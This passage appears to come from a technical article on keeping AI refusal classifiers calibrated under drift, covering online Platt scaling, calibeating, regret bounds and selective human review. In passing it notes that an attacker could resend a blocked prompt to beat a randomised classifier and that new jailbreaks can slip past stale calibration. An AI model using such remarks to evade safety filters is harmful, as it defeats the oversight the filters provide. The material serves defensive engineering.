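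An operator could also limit how far the threshold may move without a person's approval. The proof would then no longer hold, because it requires the threshold's total change to equal the sum of the updates, and the limit discards part of some updates. The false positive rate may therefore stay above its target, but operators can see this problem, and it is usually less serious than a classifier that has stopped blocking without anyone noticing.

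## Recalibrating probabilities online

Adaptive conformal inference keeps an error rate near its target, but it doesn't make the scores accurate as probabilities. People or programs that use the scores directly need a score of 0.7 to keep meaning a 70% probability, but its meaning can change without warning. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) reports that the Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, changed significantly in May 2022. Its scores became lower, so a given score meant a higher probability of toxicity than before.

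Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, correct calibration errors by adjusting the map from score to probability after every label. Their method builds on older work on forecasting against an adversary.

### Forecasting against an adversary

Suppose an adversary sees the forecast probability that a prompt is harmful before choosing its label, and picks "harmful" if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and "harmless" if it is higher. Every prompt with a forecast of 0.2, for example, then turns out to be harmful. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and no deterministic forecasting rule can avoid this.

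Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated against an adversary who knows the probabilities of the draw but not its result. Gupta and Ramdas use a version that Foster published in 1999, with possible forecasts of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The method checks how each forecast has done so far. If 30% to 40% of the prompts that got 0.35 were harmful, it can use 0.35 again. If no forecast has a record that good, there are always two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high.

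For example, suppose 52% of the prompts that got 0.45 and 47% of those that got 0.55 were harmful. Measured from the boundary at 0.5, the errors are 2 and 3 points. The method then forecasts 0.45 with probability 3/5 and 0.55 with probability 2/5. A harmful label makes the record worse if the draw was 0.45 and better if it was 0.55, and a harmless label does the reverse. The two effects, each weighted by the size of the existing error, cancel on average whichever label the adversary picks, so the errors cannot build up.

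This adversary is stronger than most attackers, who must write a prompt before the system scores it and see only whether the system blocked it. Randomising also has a drawback for a refusal classifier, because an attacker could resend a blocked prompt. With a threshold of 0.5, the system in the example would block the same prompt only 40% of the time.

### Calibrated but useless

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day, and another predicts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions help anyone plan.

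Gupta and Ramdas found the same weakness in real data when they ran Foster's randomised method on five years of hourly rain records from Pittsburgh. After about 2,000 forecasts, it predicted 0.35 every time, close to the average rain frequency of about 0.37. The method uses only past outcomes, so it cannot distinguish a rainy hour from a dry one.

A refusal classifier that gives every request the base rate of harm has the same problem, because no threshold can separate requests with identical scores.

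Foster and Hart therefore judge forecasters by the Brier score, which they split into two parts. The calibration score is the reliability term from the earlier decomposition. The refinement score is the average variance of the labels among items with the same forecast. Changing the forecast for all items in such a group alters only the calibration score. The aim is to reduce this score without mixing harmful and harmless requests that the classifier had already separated.

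### One step of online Platt scaling

Online Platt scaling keeps the classifier's ranking by starting from its scores. If $z$ is the score's logit, the forecast is $q = \sigma(az+b)$, as in ordinary Platt scaling, but the slope $a$ and offset $b$ change after each label $y$. The log loss of one forecast has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a} = (q-y)\,z, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial b} = q-y$$

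A plain gradient step subtracts a small multiple of each derivative. Suppose the slope is 1, the offset is 0, and a prompt with a logit of 2 turns out to be harmless. The forecast was $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. With a step size of 0.1,

$$a = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.88 \times 2 \approx 0.824, \qquad b = 0 - 0.1 \times 0.88 \approx -0.088$$

The next prompt with the same score gets a probability of $\sigma(0.824 \times 2 - 0.088) \approx 0.83$. If the system blocks everything above 0.85, this one label is enough to let such prompts through.

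The step also changes the forecast for every other score.

| Logit of the score | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 83% |
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| −2 | 12% | 15% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The harmless label reduced the slope, which pulled all forecasts towards the middle and made the lowest-scoring prompts look more dangerous. When most of a service's prompts score very low, doubling their forecasts matters more than the five-point correction to the highest forecasts.

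With a constant step, the changes to the offset add up just as the changes to an adaptive threshold do, so the average of $q-y$ approaches zero as long as the offset stays bounded. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) uses this idea to remove long-run bias separately for several groups of hospital patients. However, the method brings only the signed calibration error toward zero.

Gupta and Ramdas use the online Newton step, which adapts the step size. If $g_t$ holds the two derivatives for label $t$, the method computes

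$$A_t = A_{t-1} + g_t g_t^\top, \qquad (a,b) \leftarrow (a,b) - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,A_t^{-1} g_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ starts at 100 times the identity and accumulates past derivatives, so steps shrink in directions where the method has already learned a lot. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.1$, the first step in the example is 0.096, almost the same as the plain step. After 1,000 errors of this kind, the step would be about a fortieth as large. A system that has run for a long time may therefore react slowly to a new attack.

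### What the regret bound promises

Regret is the total log loss of the online forecasts minus the total for the best single slope and offset, chosen after seeing every label. If all the classifier's scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and the comparison includes only pairs with $\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \leq B$, Gupta and Ramdas show that

$$\text{regret after } T \text{ labels} \;\leq\; 2\,(e^B + 10B)\ln T + 1$$

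The bound holds for any sequence of prompts and labels, including one chosen by an adversary. With $B = 2$ and 100,000 labels, it allows an extra loss of about 0.006 per label. That is small on balanced data, where always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.69 per label. But if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, always forecasting the base rate gives a loss of only 0.008, so we can infer little from the bound about whether the forecasts are any better than that.

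The bound also grows quickly with the size of the correction. Moving from a balanced benchmark to traffic with 0.1% harmful prompts requires an offset of −6.9. Including this offset in the comparison raises the allowance to about 0.26 per label. An operator who knows the base rate should adjust for it first, so that the online method has only a small error to correct.

The condition on the scores is also a problem, because refusal classifiers often score harmless prompts far below 0.01. Raising those scores to 0.01 would satisfy the condition but erase the differences between them.

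Regret also compares the method with one fixed map. If traffic changes halfway through, the best fixed map is a compromise between the two halves, so a method can have low regret without following the change. Even if traffic doesn't change, two parameters may not be enough to describe how the frequency of harm rises with the score.

### Correcting each bin by its past

The simplest version of calibeating, from Foster and Hart, replaces each forecast with the share of positive labels among earlier cases with the same forecast. Gupta and Ramdas apply it to online Platt scaling forecasts grouped into ten bins. If the current forecast is 0.75, and 34 of the 40 labelled prompts with earlier forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 were harmful, the new forecast is 34/40, or 0.85. If the prompt turns out to be harmless, the next prompt in that bin gets a forecast of 34/41, or 0.83.

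The name comes from beating a forecaster by the amount of its own calibration error. For forecasts with $N$ distinct values, Foster and Hart prove that after $T$ labels

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{new}} \;\leq\; \text{Brier}_{\text{old}} - \text{calibration score}_{\text{old}} + N\,\frac{\ln T + 1}{T}$$

This formula also holds for any sequence of labels, but its last term can be large. In the earlier invented table of 1,000 requests, the classifier had four distinct scores and a calibration score of 0.0030. For that classifier, the formula guarantees an improvement only after about 14,000 labels.

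The ten equal bins work poorly for a refusal classifier because nearly all traffic would fall into the lowest bin, where a prompt with a 0.1% chance of being harmful would get the same forecast as one with a 9% chance. The operator could use narrower bins at the bottom, but more bins make the last term larger. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Calibeating Made Simple* that no method can avoid this growth.

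Averaging over the whole past also delays the response to new attacks. Suppose 1% of the first 10,000 labels in a bin are harmful, and a new jailbreak raises the share to 20% for the next 1,000. The bin's forecast would then be only 2.7%.

Calibeating does not guarantee that the new forecasts are calibrated, so Gupta and Ramdas run Foster's randomised method inside each bin. With ten bins and 100,000 labels, the expected calibration error is at most 11 percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, forecasting zero for every prompt has an error of 0.1 points, so this guarantee is also too weak to be of much use.

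### Experiments under drift

Gupta and Ramdas tested the methods on four public datasets about bank marketing, credit default, customer churn and fetal health. They created drift by sorting the records, for example by age in the bank data and by location in the churn data. They trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on the first 1,000 records, or 626 for fetal health, and did not update it afterward.

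They compared the raw scores with four kinds of correction:

- fixed Platt scaling, fitted once on an early batch of labels
- windowed Platt scaling, which refits both parameters every 500 labels (100 for fetal health)
- online Platt scaling
- online Platt scaling followed by calibeating, with or without randomisation

The windowed version refits on all the labels collected so far, and "window" refers only to the time between refits.

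Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the raw scores and both baselines. Adding calibeating without randomisation gave the lowest error on all four datasets, even though this version has no calibration guarantee. The forecasts separated the two classes almost as well as before. Shuffling the records to remove the drift made the differences between the methods smaller, but calibeating still performed best.

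Gupta and Ramdas acknowledge that windowed refitting did almost as well as the online version on real data. It did much worse only on artificial streams, such as one where the share of positive labels rose steadily from 50% to 90%.

In another artificial stream, drift eventually made the original model's predictions the opposite of the truth. Online Platt scaling learned a negative slope, which restored high accuracy. In a refusal classifier, a negative slope would make the system block its lowest-scoring prompts and pass its highest-scoring ones, so an operator should keep the slope positive and treat a slope near zero as a sign that the classifier needs retraining.

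None of these experiments used a refusal classifier or safety data. In all of them, the correct label arrived after every forecast, and nobody chose inputs to mislead the method.

### Later methods and a test on safety data

Later work has mostly improved the theory. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) studies how to make forecasts calibrated without losing accuracy. Hu, Tian and Yang prove that the number of labels must grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^3$ to reach a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ while increasing the Brier score by at most $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. They also give a method that achieves this rate.

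They tested it on a network that tells cats from dogs, using 2,000 images replayed 100 times. Halfway through, they began flipping 20% of the labels at random. The network's calibration error was 15.4%. Calibeating reduced it to 5.8%, their recalibration method to 1.2%, and the two together to 1.3%. Their method alone had an accuracy of 78.6%, below the roughly 82% expected from the unchanged network, but the combination reached 82.4%. Because the images repeated, this stream was much easier to learn from than real traffic.

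*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to that of a refusal classifier, which is deciding which chatbot answers a person should review. GPT-5.4 judges each answer eight times, and the share of "safe" votes is the confidence score. People review every answer that scores below a threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. The system recalibrates the scores with an increasing step function and learns only from reviewed answers, weighting each by the inverse of its chance of review.

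The goal is to let no more than a chosen share of unsafe answers go unreviewed. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on 7,040 answers from SORRY-Bench and 1,361 from StrongREJECT, two sets with human safety labels. On both, recalibrating the scores saved more review work than adjusting the threshold alone. The share of unsafe answers that went unreviewed stayed close to the target on SORRY-Bench and slightly exceeded it on StrongREJECT.

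These results concern review effort, and Gibbs and colleagues do not report how well the recalibrated scores matched the frequency of harm. Unsafe answers were also common, at 30% and 21% of the two sets. With a threshold step size of $\eta$ and $n$ unsafe answers expected in the stream, the guaranteed gap between the escape rate and its target is

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

With a step size of 0.1 and spot checks on 1% of answers, guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point requires 11,000 unsafe answers. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting that many takes 11 million answers and at least 110,000 reviews. Gibbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare.

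*CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On unseen datasets, these models still ranked verdicts well, but the best ECE was 0.206, so their probabilities needed recalibration.

### Labels for a refusal classifier

The guarantees for online Platt scaling and calibeating depend on the number of labelled prompts, not the total number of prompts. A team that labels 1,000 random prompts a day needs 100 days to collect the 100,000 labels used in the examples. Unlabelled scores cannot fully replace these labels. Shire and Kim cite a result showing that, for probes that predict a vision-language model's mistakes, no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every model update.

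Harmful examples are the scarcest. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 random labels contain about 100 harmful prompts. Even if the slope is known, those 100 prompts determine the offset only to within about ±0.2, so a low predicted probability could be off by a fifth. With ten harmful prompts, it could be off by nearly a factor of two.

Refitting on recent labels only stops old traffic from affecting the map, but at this base rate, a window of 1,000 random labels has a 37% chance of containing no harmful prompts. In that case, forecasting zero for every prompt minimizes the log loss, so the fitted offset falls without limit. The operator can prevent this by restricting how far each refit can move the parameters, or by keeping harmful examples for longer and correcting for their larger share.

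Selective review causes different errors depending on how reviewers choose prompts. If they choose by score alone, the labels at each reviewed score are unbiased, but there are none at the scores they skip. Platt scaling extends the curve from high scores to low ones, where it may be badly wrong. Calibeating never updates a bin that has no labels. If reviewers also use other information, such as a user's complaint, the labels are biased even among prompts with the same score. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the same problem in medicine, where the choice of patients for a test depends on more than the heart recording given to the model.

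*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of how learning can go wrong when a model sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. In the example, all the accepted cases turn out positive, so training on them always pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, whatever the truth about the rejected cases.

Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of review removes the bias, but it can make one-label updates unstable. Suppose reviewers check one in 500 of the prompts that passed and find an attack with a logit of −5, a score of 0.7%. The weighting multiplies its derivatives by 500. From a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would change the slope to about −247 and reverse the ranking. If this were the first update, a Newton step with the paper's settings would move the slope by less than 0.01,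 because the large derivatives also enter the matrix that shrinks the steps. Later errors of the same kind would then also have almost no effect.

Refitting at intervals on all the weighted labels avoids both extremes, because the size of the step doesn't depend on a single label. Windowed refitting did nearly as well as online updates on Gupta and Ramdas's real data, so it is probably the better starting point for a refusal classifier with few labels. A single attack with a weight of 500 can still dominate the fit. Before using a new map, the operator should therefore recompute it without each heavily weighted label and check how far the forecasts move.
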